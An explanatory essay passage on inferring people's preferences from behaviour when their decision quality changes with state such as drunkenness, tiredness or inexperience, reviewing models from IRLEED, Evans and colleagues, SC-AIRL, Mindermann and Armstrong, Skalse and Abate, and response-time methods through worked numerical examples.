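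When IRLEED updates its estimate of the shared reward, it multiplies the difference between each demonstrator's behaviour and the model's prediction by β_i, so more precise demonstrators have more influence on the estimate. An observer who knew which choices Nadia made sober and which she made drunk could treat the two sets as coming from two demonstrators.

In a gridworld with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than ordinary IRL's across 121 combinations of precision and distortion. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but had badly distorted rewards. In Lunar Lander, IRLEED learned only from recordings of demonstrators who were imprecise and had distorted rewards, and it scored 1.34 times as high as the best of them. The IRL algorithm it builds on scored 0.81 times as high. With clean demonstrations, the two scored nearly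 the same.

Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined recordings of a trained program and of skilled people playing two Atari games. In Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910 and the IRL algorithm scored 755. In Qbert, the scores were 9,336 and 8,182. However, the human recordings came from screenshots whose colours and timing differed from the simulator's, so the gain may reflect better handling of mismatched data rather than a better model of human mistakes. They did not check whether the inferred rewards were correct outside the gridworld, and they offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers rewards better than ordinary IRL.

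It is tempting to replace β_i with β_i(s) in this model, but the way IRLEED calculates future value would cause a problem. It uses a "soft" value,

V(s) = (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·Q(s, a)),

which counts randomness in future choices as a benefit. For Nadia's drunken choice of platform, this gives 5·log(e² + 1), or about 10.6. That is more than the 10 she would get by always choosing the right platform, and well above the 8.8 she can actually expect. If β varied by situation, an agent who used soft values would be drawn towards places where it chooses badly, much like Nadia in Lerner's model.

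### Boltzmann errors and lapses

Unlike the Boltzmann (softmax) formula, ILEED's formula for discrete actions doesn't include the actions' values, so errors don't become rarer as the stakes rise. A demonstrator with an expertise of 0.9 and five available actions takes each of them at least 2% of the time, even one that leads into lava.

The two kinds of error can look identical until the stakes change. The table shows how often Nadia picks the worse of two options when their values differ by 1 and when they differ by 10.

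| How Nadia makes errors | Errors at a gap of 1 | Errors at a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 12% | almost 0% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.2 | 45% | 12% |
| Lapses in 90% of choices, otherwise perfect | 45% | 45% |
| Lapses in 10% of choices, otherwise Boltzmann with β = 2 | 16% | 5% |

When she lapses, she picks at random and gets the better option half the time, so a lapse rate of 90% produces errors in 45% of choices.

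Mistaking lapses for Boltzmann errors can badly distort the inferred preferences. Suppose Nadia lapses in 10% of her choices and otherwise always picks the better option. She picks the better option 95% of the time, whether the gap is 1 or 30. An observer who assumes β = 2 and no lapses will infer a gap of about 1.5 in both cases. The observer will conclude that avoiding a dish she is allergic to matters no more to her than having noodles instead of a kebab.

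Allowing for lapses also makes the observer less likely to be misled by a single mistake. If an observer who assumes β = 5 also assumes that she picks at random 10% of the time, one kebab order favours a preference for kebabs by only 17 to 1, instead of 148 to 1. However high β is, the ratio can't exceed 19 to 1, because even someone who strongly prefers noodles would order a kebab 5% of the time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Christiano and colleagues likewise assumed in 2017 that people comparing clips of behaviour answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Boltzmann rule.

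An observer who isn't sure which kind of error to expect can include both:

P(a | s) = (1 − λ(s))·exp(β(s)·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β(s)·Q(s, b)) + λ(s)/n.

Here λ(s) is the lapse rate and n is the number of actions. Choices with very high stakes reveal λ(s), because Boltzmann errors are very rare at those stakes. Choices with lower stakes show how quickly errors become more common as the gap in value shrinks.

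Multiplying the stakes by a known factor gives a sharper test. Raising the stakes tenfold multiplies the log odds of Nadia choosing the better option by ten if she makes only Boltzmann errors, and leaves them unchanged if she makes only lapses. But paying her ten times as much may not make the choice ten times as important to her. It may also make her concentrate, in which case her lapse rate would fall as the stakes rise and her lapses would look like Boltzmann errors.

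Ordinary records of her journeys can also help distinguish Boltzmann errors from lapses, as long as the observer has some idea which decisions matter. Boltzmann errors should cluster at turnings where a mistake delays her by a minute or two, whereas lapses should be just as common at a turning where a mistake could make her miss the last train.

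## What if the state changes planning or beliefs instead of adding random error?

A positive β(s) can't represent a false belief or a failure to look ahead. The usual way to model such errors is inverse planning. The observer writes down how an agent with given preferences, beliefs and habits of planning would act, and then works backwards from the actions:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ)·P(θ).

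Here θ is everything the observer doesn't know about the agent, and P(θ) is how plausible each value of θ was before the observer saw the actions. The observer computes P(actions | θ) by simulating the agent's planning.

Suppose that before the woman walks to the closed cafe, the observer thinks there is a 90% chance she wants coffee and a 10% chance she just wants a walk in that direction. If she wants the walk, she always goes, but if she wants coffee, she goes only when she thinks the cafe is open. When calm, she misremembers the opening hours 5% of the time, so the coffee explanation has a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 against 0.1 for the walk, and the probability that she wanted coffee is 31%. If stress raises her error rate to 40%, that probability rises to 78%. An observer who assumes she knows the hours would put it at zero. Stress therefore changes what the observer should infer from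 the walk, even though her preferences and β stay the same.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues applied this method to false beliefs and time inconsistency. Their agent follows the Boltzmann rule, but it may be wrong about the world. It assigns a probability to each way the world might be and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes more. It may also discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward at delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience.

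Hyperbolic discounting leads people to reverse their plans. With a discount rate of k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

The model therefore has to specify whether the agent anticipates that it will weigh rewards differently later. A naive agent plans as if its future self will weigh rewards the way it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly. To value a plan, the naive agent predicts its choice d steps ahead by discounting rewards according to their delay from today. The sophisticated agent restarts the delay at zero for each future choice, because that is how it will discount when it makes that choice.

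Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference on a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the cafe but goes into the second donut shop on the way. Her choice is odd whatever she wants, because the first branch was closer if she wanted a donut, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the cafe. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the second donut shop and reaches the cafe.

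The same preferences can produce both routes. Suppose k = 1, a donut gives 10 on arrival and −9 one step later, and a meal at the cafe gives 3 and then 5. Without discounting, the donut is worth 1 and the meal 8.

| Destination | Value at the start | Value one step from the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|
| First donut shop, 3 steps away | 0.70 | – |
| Second donut shop, 4 steps away | 0.50 | 2.00 |
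| Cafe by the short route, 6 steps away | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| Cafe by the long route, 8 steps away | 0.83 | – |

Alice is naive. She sets out for the cafe because it has the highest value at the start, 1.05, but outside the donut shop she values a donut at 2.00 and the cafe at 1.75, so she chooses the donut. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route would end in a donut, worth only 0.50 to her at the start, so she takes the long route. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to the first donut shop.

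When the observer knows that Alice has accurate beliefs, the model's two main explanations of her walk are that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donut. For Beth, Evans and colleagues add the possibility that the noodle shop is closed and she doesn't know it. Her long walk might then have been a trip to the noodle shop that ended at the cafe. In the model, if Beth strongly believed that the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, the observer learns nothing from the walk about how much she likes them.

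They also gave the model three walks by one agent, who ended up at the donut shop twice and the cafe once. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. The 0.59 would be higher if the observer gave high noise a lower prior probability.

### Do people reason the same way?

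Alice is a drawn character, so no one can check her true preferences. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model's inferences with those of human judges, assuming that people are good at interpreting simple everyday behaviour.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier walks that suggested she liked the cafe. They rated several explanations, and gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. The second experiment left out the earlier walks and didn't tell people that the agent was well informed. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's. Both people and the model ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation as explanations.

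The model ranks temptation lower because temptation explains Alice's behavior only for a narrow range of values. In the example above, if we scale both parts of the cafe meal up or down together, a tempted Alice behaves as she does only when the meal's total value is between about 5.3 and 9.1. Below that she goes to the first donut shop, and above it she walks on to the cafe. A false belief that the first donut shop is closed explains her behavior for many more combinations of values.

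In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority that matches the model's 0.59, but 27 people out of 50 is weak evidence for that. Their margin of 7 percentage points looks like one standard error, and a 95% interval would run from about 40% to 68%. The result does count against the rule that people like best whatever they choose most often, because most judges following that rule would have picked donuts.

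Agreement with human judges is also a limited test. If people tend to see temptation where there is none, a model that matches their judgments will make the same mistake.

### Foreseeing a bad decision

The difference between naive and sophisticated agents also matters for temporary impairment, as it did for Nadia's train ticket. Ravi is going to a party where he will get drunk. Taking his car has a utility of 2 because it is convenient. Once there, he can leave it and take a taxi home, which has a utility of −3 including the trouble of fetching the car, or drive home drunk, which has a utility of −20. Taking taxis both ways has a total utility of −2.

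If Ravi expects to choose well at the end of the night, the car is worth 2 − 3 = −1, which beats −2, so he takes it. Suppose instead that he expects his β to be 0.05 by then. The gap between the two ways home is 17, so he foresees driving with probability

1/(1 + exp(0.05 × 17)) ≈ 0.30.

The car is now worth about 2 − (0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 20) = −6.1, and he takes a taxi to the party.

An observer who assumes that Ravi chooses perfectly concludes that the car's convenience is worth less than 1 to him, since otherwise he would have taken it. Its true value is 2. An observer who knows what Ravi expects can conclude only that the value is below about 6.1, which is less precise but correct. Seeing him take a taxi to fifty more parties won't correct the first observer's error. Neither will lowering β for the choice of transport, because Ravi makes that choice well, while sober.

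Now suppose a friend has the same preferences and is affected by drink in the same way, but wrongly expects to choose well. He takes his car to every party and drives home drunk 30% of the time, for an average result of −6.1. The observer now gets the convenience of the car roughly right, but greatly underestimates how much he dislikes driving home drunk. At an assumed β of 1, driving on 30% of nights implies that he considers it only 0.85 worse than a taxi, when he actually considers it 17 worse.

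So the observer needs to know both how impaired each man gets and how impaired he believes he will get, since that belief can be wrong.

### Plans made a few steps at a time

Ravi and Alice think their options through to the end, even if they misjudge their future selves. People often start acting before they finish planning, and we expect them to do this more when they are tired or distracted.

Suppose a tired woman heading for a museum turns into an alley, walks ten steps to a wall and turns back. Each step into the alley adds two steps to her trip, one in and one out. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she takes each such step with probability 0.12. The rule treats every step as a separate mistake, so the probability of ten in a row is less than one in a billion. If an observer using the rule starts out thinking that the museum and something in the alley are equally likely to be her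 goal, the observer will end up favoring the alley by about 485 million to 1.

Now suppose she looks only a few steps ahead, so the alley and the street look equally good from the junction. She enters the alley with probability one half and keeps going until she sees the wall. Her only mistake was at the junction, and the other nine steps followed from it, so the odds in favour of an alley goal are only 2 to 1 when she reaches the wall. They should fall sharply when she turns round.

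*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan a little at a time, as does *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary and colleagues). The observer keeps a set of guesses about the agent's goal and partial plan, and extends each guess only when it observes a new action. This lets the observer infer a goal without solving the whole planning problem for every possible goal, even when the agent backtracks or fails irreversibly.

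*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) presents a later version. At each step, the agent runs a short search to improve its estimates of its actions' values, then applies the Boltzmann rule to those estimates. The amount of search and β are set separately, so a state like tiredness could shorten the search without changing β, or change β without shortening the search. Alanqary and colleagues go further and let the agent be mistaken about the goal itself, like their speller who confidently builds "firey".

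These models have not replaced the simpler random-error model. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a system that infers goals from descriptions in ordinary language, calculates the cost of the optimal plan and adds Boltzmann noise. Its designers acknowledge that this noise covers only non-systematic errors, and cite Alanqary and colleagues among the alternatives.

### A planning depth that depends on the situation

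The amount of planning can also change from moment to moment. Kim and colleagues try to infer it together with the reward function, using SC-AIRL (State-Conditional Adversarial IRL). This method builds on AIRL, a standard method in which a classifier learns to distinguish a person's actions from those of a simulated policy. The reward function is part of the classifier, and the policy learns to earn that reward, which makes its actions harder to distinguish from the person's.

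SC-AIRL replaces the single policy with several, which share one reward function but differ in planning depth. The policy with depth h adds up the next h rewards explicitly,

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1)·r_(h−1),

where γ = 0.99 slightly discounts later rewards, and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that. Once training has finished, a small network called the router learns how much weight to give each depth in each situation. The predicted probability of an action is

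P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s)·π_h(a | s),

where p(h | s) is the router's weight for depth h, and π_h(a | s) is the probability that the policy with that depth takes action a.

The researchers tested this on recordings of two computer games. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads on foot. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrians and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the drivers. The table shows how often players took the action to which each model gave the highest probability, on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training.

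| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, with a mix that stays fixed during each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL beats standard AIRL by about 9 or 10 percentage points in both games. The third row uses the same policies with a fixed mix, so letting the depth change during an episode accounts for 3.0 points of this gain among the pedestrians and 4.3 among the drivers. Direct imitation predicts better still. The drivers left the controls alone about 79% of the time, so always predicting "do nothing" would beat SC-AIRL on this measure.

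SC-AIRL's better predictions don't show that it inferred the players' preferences more accurately. Kim and colleagues found that its reward function had an average correlation with the one from standard AIRL of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Reward functions from two runs of SC-AIRL on the same players correlate at about 0.80 and 0.87, respectively. The two methods therefore learn similar rewards, especially for the drivers, and much of the improvement in prediction probably comes from the planning side of the model. Similar rewards can also be wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues say they don't treat the inferred reward as the true one or expect it to carry over to other environments.

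The reward learned by SC-AIRL is harder to interpret because the policies also received a fixed penalty for collisions during training and, in the pedestrian game, a bonus for finishing. The learned reward therefore leaves out some of what keeps the simulated pedestrians out of traffic.

The inferred reward partly separates what players want from what they do. Kim and colleagues sorted the pedestrian game into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the player was on a road and how close the cars were. The reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although players waited more often than they stepped forward in six. We would hope to see this if people wait in order to cross safely, not because they like waiting. But standard AIRL's reward showed the same pattern, so finding it did not require varying the depth.

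A policy with a small planning depth h relies more on a rough learned estimate of later rewards. This is a reasonable description of acting on habit, but it isn't quite the same as failing to think about the future. If each policy's estimate were perfect, the choice of h would on average make no difference to how the policy judged its actions. Near a vehicle, the router shifted towards smaller depths for pedestrians and larger ones for drivers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a change in random error near vehicles could produce such a shift without any change in depth.

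The router's inputs are the cars, lanes and time left, with nothing about the player, so the router, like Lerner's β(s), can't represent the effect of a bad night's sleep. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the inferred depth by changing how far ahead a participant can think, for instance with time pressure. This would show whether the inferred depth changes when the person's planning does.

### Agents that are still learning

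Beliefs also change when people learn. Nearly all IRL methods assume a fixed policy, so they treat a new driver's early mistakes as evidence about what the driver wants.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a learner's choices can reveal more about their preferences than those of someone who already knows the environment. In their simplest example, a person chooses between two buttons that each give an apple or a banana. If both buttons give either fruit with equal probability, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner doesn't know the probabilities, so if she likes apples and a button gives her one, she becomes more likely to press it again.

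Suppose the fruit she prefers is worth 1 and the other −1, and she moves her estimate for the button halfway from zero to the result. With β = 2, she presses the same button again with probability 0.73 if she prefers apples and 0.27 if she prefers bananas. One repeated press therefore favours apples by 2.7 to 1, although the buttons are identical.

In a larger test, Giles and Chan simulated learners and fully informed agents on a five-by-five grid with 25 candidate reward functions. The learners revealed more about their reward function than the informed agents did at β = 2, but less at β = 10. These advantages depended on the observer using the right model of the agent. When an observer treated a learner as fully informed, 181 demonstrations barely raised the probability of the true reward function above its initial 4%. The early demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the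 common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

The observer didn't need to know exactly how the agent learned. In one set of tests, a number between 0 and 1 controlled how much the learner relied on the rewards that followed an action rather than on its own running estimates. When the true number was 0.5, the observer could assume any value from 0 to 0.8 and still give the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. Chan and colleagues later found a similar tolerance for inexact assumptions about an agent's biases. All the learners were simulated, though, and the observer always knew β.

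*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, examines what an observer can guarantee when inferring the preferences of two kinds of learner. The guarantees differ sharply between the two.

A no-regret learner is an agent whose average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn what such an agent likes best by guessing that its latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total shortfall after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 + f(T). But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the agent likes everything else. Suppose someone orders noodles every day from the start. Her shortfall would be zero whether noodles were the only dish she liked or she liked every dish equally. The observer can't distinguish these cases,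 so in the worst case the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to T.

The other kind of learner follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and improves its estimates of the rewards over time. The observer can recover the sizes of this learner's preferences, up to a constant added to all of them, by counting how often it has chosen each option, taking the logarithms of the shares, and dividing by β. If the total error in the learner's estimates grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average error tends to zero. The guarantee starts once the learner has tried every option, and it weakens when some options are chosen very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture similar guarantees for two other measures of error but haven't proved them.

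The method works because a learner's early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. Suppose Nadia has just moved to town and picks at random for her first 20 orders, then chooses noodles 88% of the time (β = 2, with a true gap of 1). The observer infers a gap of 0.71 after 100 orders and 0.96 after 1,000.

Recurring impairment doesn't fade like this. If Nadia is drunk for half her orders, and on those nights wrongly thinks the noodle shop has probably closed, her estimates never settle and the total error grows in proportion to the number of orders. If she chooses noodles 55% of the time when drunk, the same method gives a gap of about 0.46 however long the observer waits.

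## When can preferences be told apart from changes in decision quality?

A lower β and a smaller gap in value explain Nadia's drunk orders equally well, because under the Boltzmann rule the log odds of her choices equal β times the gap. With unlimited data on her drunk orders, an observer could recover this product but not β or the gap separately, so only the product is identifiable.

What an assistant should order for Nadia depends on which account is right. If drinking only makes her choose badly, she would still be glad to get her usual noodles. If it has made her almost stop caring which dinner she gets, the assistant may as well order the cheaper one.

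Choice rates can rule out some explanations. If 60% of Nadia's drunk orders were for kebabs, a lower but still positive β could not explain the switch. But this rules out a change in β only if the observer already assumes that β is positive.

### A planner for every reward function

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) ask what an observer can infer without even assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) that would produce it. Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because one planner ignores its input and always produces this policy. Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help narrow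 these down.

This matters when acting on the inferred preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations. To test it, Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of each pair of preferences and decision procedure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose Nadia always orders noodles when sober and kebabs when drunk. Most people would say that she prefers noodles and that drink makes her choose badly, but three strange pairs produce the same orders.

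| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and outputs her actual policy | Zero for everything | She has no preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always gets exactly what she wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants to avoid |

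A program for any of these strange pairs can be only slightly longer than a description of her policy. No pair that reproduces the policy can be much simpler than that description, so the strange pairs are among the simplest.

The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it applies. For example, Mindermann and Armstrong note that anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair had the shortest code.

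Another problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, the policy stays the same and the program barely gets longer. Doing this to the sensible explanation of Nadia's orders gives an explanation in which she prefers kebabs and being sober makes her choose badly.

Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that preference inference is hopeless. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these "normative assumptions", and the Boltzmann rule with a positive β is one of them. This rule excludes the first row of the table, because someone with no preferences would choose at random. It also excludes the third row and the reversed explanation. If the reward function can depend on Nadia's internal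 state, the rule still allows the second row, in which she simply wants kebabs when she is drunk. The observer still has to decide how much her preferences can change.

### Learning how someone plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an observer could learn the planner from data with fewer assumptions than usual. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward function in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

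The experiments used 12 simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or costly squares. The demonstrators included optimal, short-sighted and overconfident agents, each with and without Boltzmann noise. A neural network served as the planner. In the first method, the network learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards, and the observer then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. In the second, the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted while the observer inferred the rewards. The score is the reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

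| What the observer assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal, and the network learns the rest | 86.4% |
| Some rewards are known, and the network learns the planner from them | 89.5% |
| Neither, and the network learns the planner from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row shows that, with the optimal demonstrator, the network that learned from scratch predicted 72% of actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the one that started near optimal. Yet the first network's inferred rewards were almost useless. As Mindermann and Armstrong warned, an observer therefore can't use predictive accuracy to check whether the inferred preferences are right.

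Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is small compared with the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact calculation also scored higher than both learning methods for the other five demonstrators without noise. But it did very badly with several of the noisy ones, and its average over all 12 was only 71.9%. Their conclusion therefore seems too pessimistic about learning the planner when demonstrators are noisy, though they tested no real people.

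Temporary impairment violates the first assumption, because Nadia may plan differently when drunk. An observer could learn a separate planner for each state, but it would be risky to assume that drunk Nadia is close to optimal. Using known rewards is more promising. Researchers could pay her for points in a game, once sober and once drunk, and measure how well she pursues them. This assumes that she cares about the points as much when drunk as when sober.

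### What remains ambiguous when the decision model is known

Suppose the observer knows the correct decision model, including β. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions then produce the same behaviour in a Boltzmann-rational agent only if they differ by a combination of two changes, neither of which affects how the reward function ranks policies in that environment.

One of these is potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a situation and takes it back when the agent leaves. If later rewards count in full, giving Nadia 5 for reaching a bridge and taking 5 away when she leaves it doesn't change the total reward for any route home. The other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. If a bus is late half the time, a reward of 4 when it is on time and 0 when it is late makes it as attractive as a reward of 2 either way.

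The same two ambiguities remain if the agent uses the "soft" values described earlier, which count randomness in future choices as a benefit. The observer learns less if the agent is perfectly optimal. The observer can then identify the best policies, provided the agent uses all the equally good actions, but generally can't rank the others. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that mistakes can be informative.

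These guarantees hold only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the probabilities of outcomes, the remaining ambiguity includes reward functions that are as wrong as their measure allows. The same is true if the agent discounts the future differently, provided that its actions affect what happens next. These are worst-case results, but alcohol could plausibly change both the probabilities of outcomes and how much the agent discounts the future.

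Suppose a sober Nadia has a 1% chance of falling into the canal if she walks home along the towpath, and her choices show that the towpath is worth 1 to her on average. Getting home dry and falling in might both be worth 1, or getting home dry might be worth 2 and falling in −98. Her sober choices fit both cases, so an observer needs other information to tell them apart, such as the fact that people dislike falling into canals. If drink raises her chance of falling in to 10%, the towpath is still worth 1 in the first case but −8 in the second.

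### Anchor choices

Skalse and Abate take β as given, but an observer of Nadia has to find out how it changes. To do so, the observer can use an anchor choice, which is a choice she faces in several internal states and for which the observer assumes her preferences stay the same. Dinner can serve as the anchor if drinking doesn't affect how much she prefers noodles.

Let the gap between noodles and kebabs be 1. Nadia's log odds of choosing noodles are 2 when sober and 0.2 when drunk, so β has fallen from 2 to 0.2. Suppose the observer sees her choose between a taxi and the night bus only when she is drunk, and her log odds of taking the taxi are 0.6. The gap between the taxi and the bus is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so her preference for the taxi over the bus is three times as strong as her preference for noodles over kebabs.

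The anchor also lets the observer compare the journey home with choices that Nadia makes only when sober. If her log odds of choosing ice cream over fruit are 1, the gap between the two desserts is 1/2 = 0.5, so the journey matters six times as much to her as dessert. An observer without the anchor would think dessert mattered more, because 1 is greater than 0.6.

This relies on two assumptions. The first is that the gap in the anchor choice stays the same. If drink halves how much Nadia cares about dinner, the gap falls to 0.5, her drunk β must be 0.4, and the taxi is worth only 1.5 more than the bus. The second is that drink lowers β equally for dinner and transport. Ghosal and colleagues' participants could be reliable in one task and unreliable in another a few minutes later, so the anchor should resemble the choice it helps to interpret.

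A second anchor gives a partial check. If drink only lowers β, Nadia's log odds of choosing comedies over thrillers should also fall tenfold. If they fall only from 1 to 0.8, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. But they would also fall tenfold if drink made her care ten times less about everything, so the check can't distinguish these two explanations. The distinction matters when the observer has to weigh what she wants drunk against what she wants sober. It doesn't matter when the observer only wants to know how she would trade a taxi against noodles while drunk, because the ratio of the two gaps is the same either way.

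Anchor choices also need a lot of data. With 100 drunk orders, the estimated log odds of 0.2 have a standard error of about 0.2, so the observer can't be sure that β is above zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 10,000 orders. A pair with a larger gap would help when Nadia is drunk. But if the gap is too large, she will almost never choose the worse option when sober, and the observer won't be able to measure her sober log odds.

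### Why Lerner needs several people

One person's routes reveal only the product of cost and β, so Lerner uses several people with the same reward function, who serve much the same purpose as an anchor. Suppose x is how dark a street is and y is how crowded it is. From Nadia's routes, the observer works out that the product is (x + 2y)(3x + y), but either factor could be the cost. If a friend's product is (x + 2y)(x + 4y), the observer takes the common factor, x + 2y, to be their shared cost.

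The common factor isn't necessarily the cost. Two people could want different things but be careless in the same places, in which case the common factor would describe their carelessness. Lerner considers a shared reward function a fair assumption when an experiment gives everyone the same clear goal, and suggests checking this assumption by asking participants which recorded attempts best achieve that goal.

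If the observer treats sober and drunk Nadia as the two people, the common factor is whatever drinking leaves unchanged. If drinking changes only what she wants, that factor could be her carelessness. The method also fails if the two sets of rationality weights are proportional, because the two products then have both factors in common.

### Response times

Two people can choose noodles equally often, one after long thought and the other at once. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain choices and response times together, treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option, while random fluctuations push it both ways. The person chooses when it reaches a threshold, b for one option or −b for the other. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous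 Preferences*, set the speed of the drift, v, equal to the difference in value between the two options. The probability of choosing the better option is then

1/(1 + exp(−2bv)).

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2b, so a cautious person with a high threshold makes fewer mistakes. Choices alone reveal only the product bv, which is the same problem as before. The average response time is

(b/v)·tanh(bv),

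where tanh(bv) is the proportion of choices for the better option minus the proportion for the worse one. Dividing this difference by the average response time gives v/b. An observer who knows both bv and v/b can work out b and v separately.

The table shows what this would mean for Nadia, measuring time in minutes for the calculation.

| Nadia's state | Threshold b | Drift v | Orders noodles | Average time |
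|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 1 | 1 | 88% | 46 seconds |
| Drunk and hasty | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 0.6 seconds |
| Drunk, with weaker drift | 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 60 seconds |

The last two rows have the same choice rates, but their average decision times differ by a factor of 100. If drinking makes Nadia hasty, an observer who times her choices can tell that she still prefers noodles as strongly as before.

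Echenique and colleagues study a harder case, in which many anonymous people with different preferences each make a single choice. They assume that everyone has the same threshold, which amounts to assuming the same β. Their method estimates this threshold mainly from the fastest responses, then uses it to estimate the average preference. On simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later payments, it did as well as a method that was given the threshold in advance. A method that used only choices had an error that more data didn't remove. Mixing sober and drunk people would probably violate the common-threshold assumption, but the paper suggests some adjustments for when thresholds differ.

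Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to predict the choices of people unlike those in the training data. Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Given some of a new person's choices, it predicts the next one without further training. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that a simplified transformer given only choices can keep making wrong predictions for some people, even with unlimited data.

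Under the Boltzmann rule with a known β, choice frequencies reveal the strength of a preference as well as its direction, so Sun and colleagues go too far when they explain the theorem by saying that choices reveal only direction. Ordinary logistic regression could recover the new person's reward function from the same choices, given enough variety in the options. The theorem shows a limit of the simplified transformer, which applies a fixed linear calculation to a nonlinear relationship.

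Response times remove this obstacle. The average choice, scored as +1 or −1, divided by the average response time is proportional to the difference in value, so a linear calculation is enough. Sun and colleagues prove that the prediction error then shrinks to zero as the data grows, including the number of people who share each reward function. In simulations with the language model GPT-2, adding response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for unfamiliar kinds of people but lowered it slightly for familiar ones. On real food choices by 42 participants, accuracy for people left out of training rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model was given 16 of their choices. This test measured only whether the model predicted choices, so it doesn't establish that the model recovered the right preferences.

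### When impairment changes speed or caution

Sun and colleagues fix the threshold at one half, and note that any other threshold can be absorbed into the reward function. Fixing it is harmless if the threshold never changes. In the table above, though, v/b is 1 when Nadia is sober and 10 when she is drunk and hasty. Her preference for noodles is the same in both states, but an observer who assumes a constant threshold would conclude from this ratio that she cares ten times more about them when drunk, and from choice rates alone that she cares ten times less.

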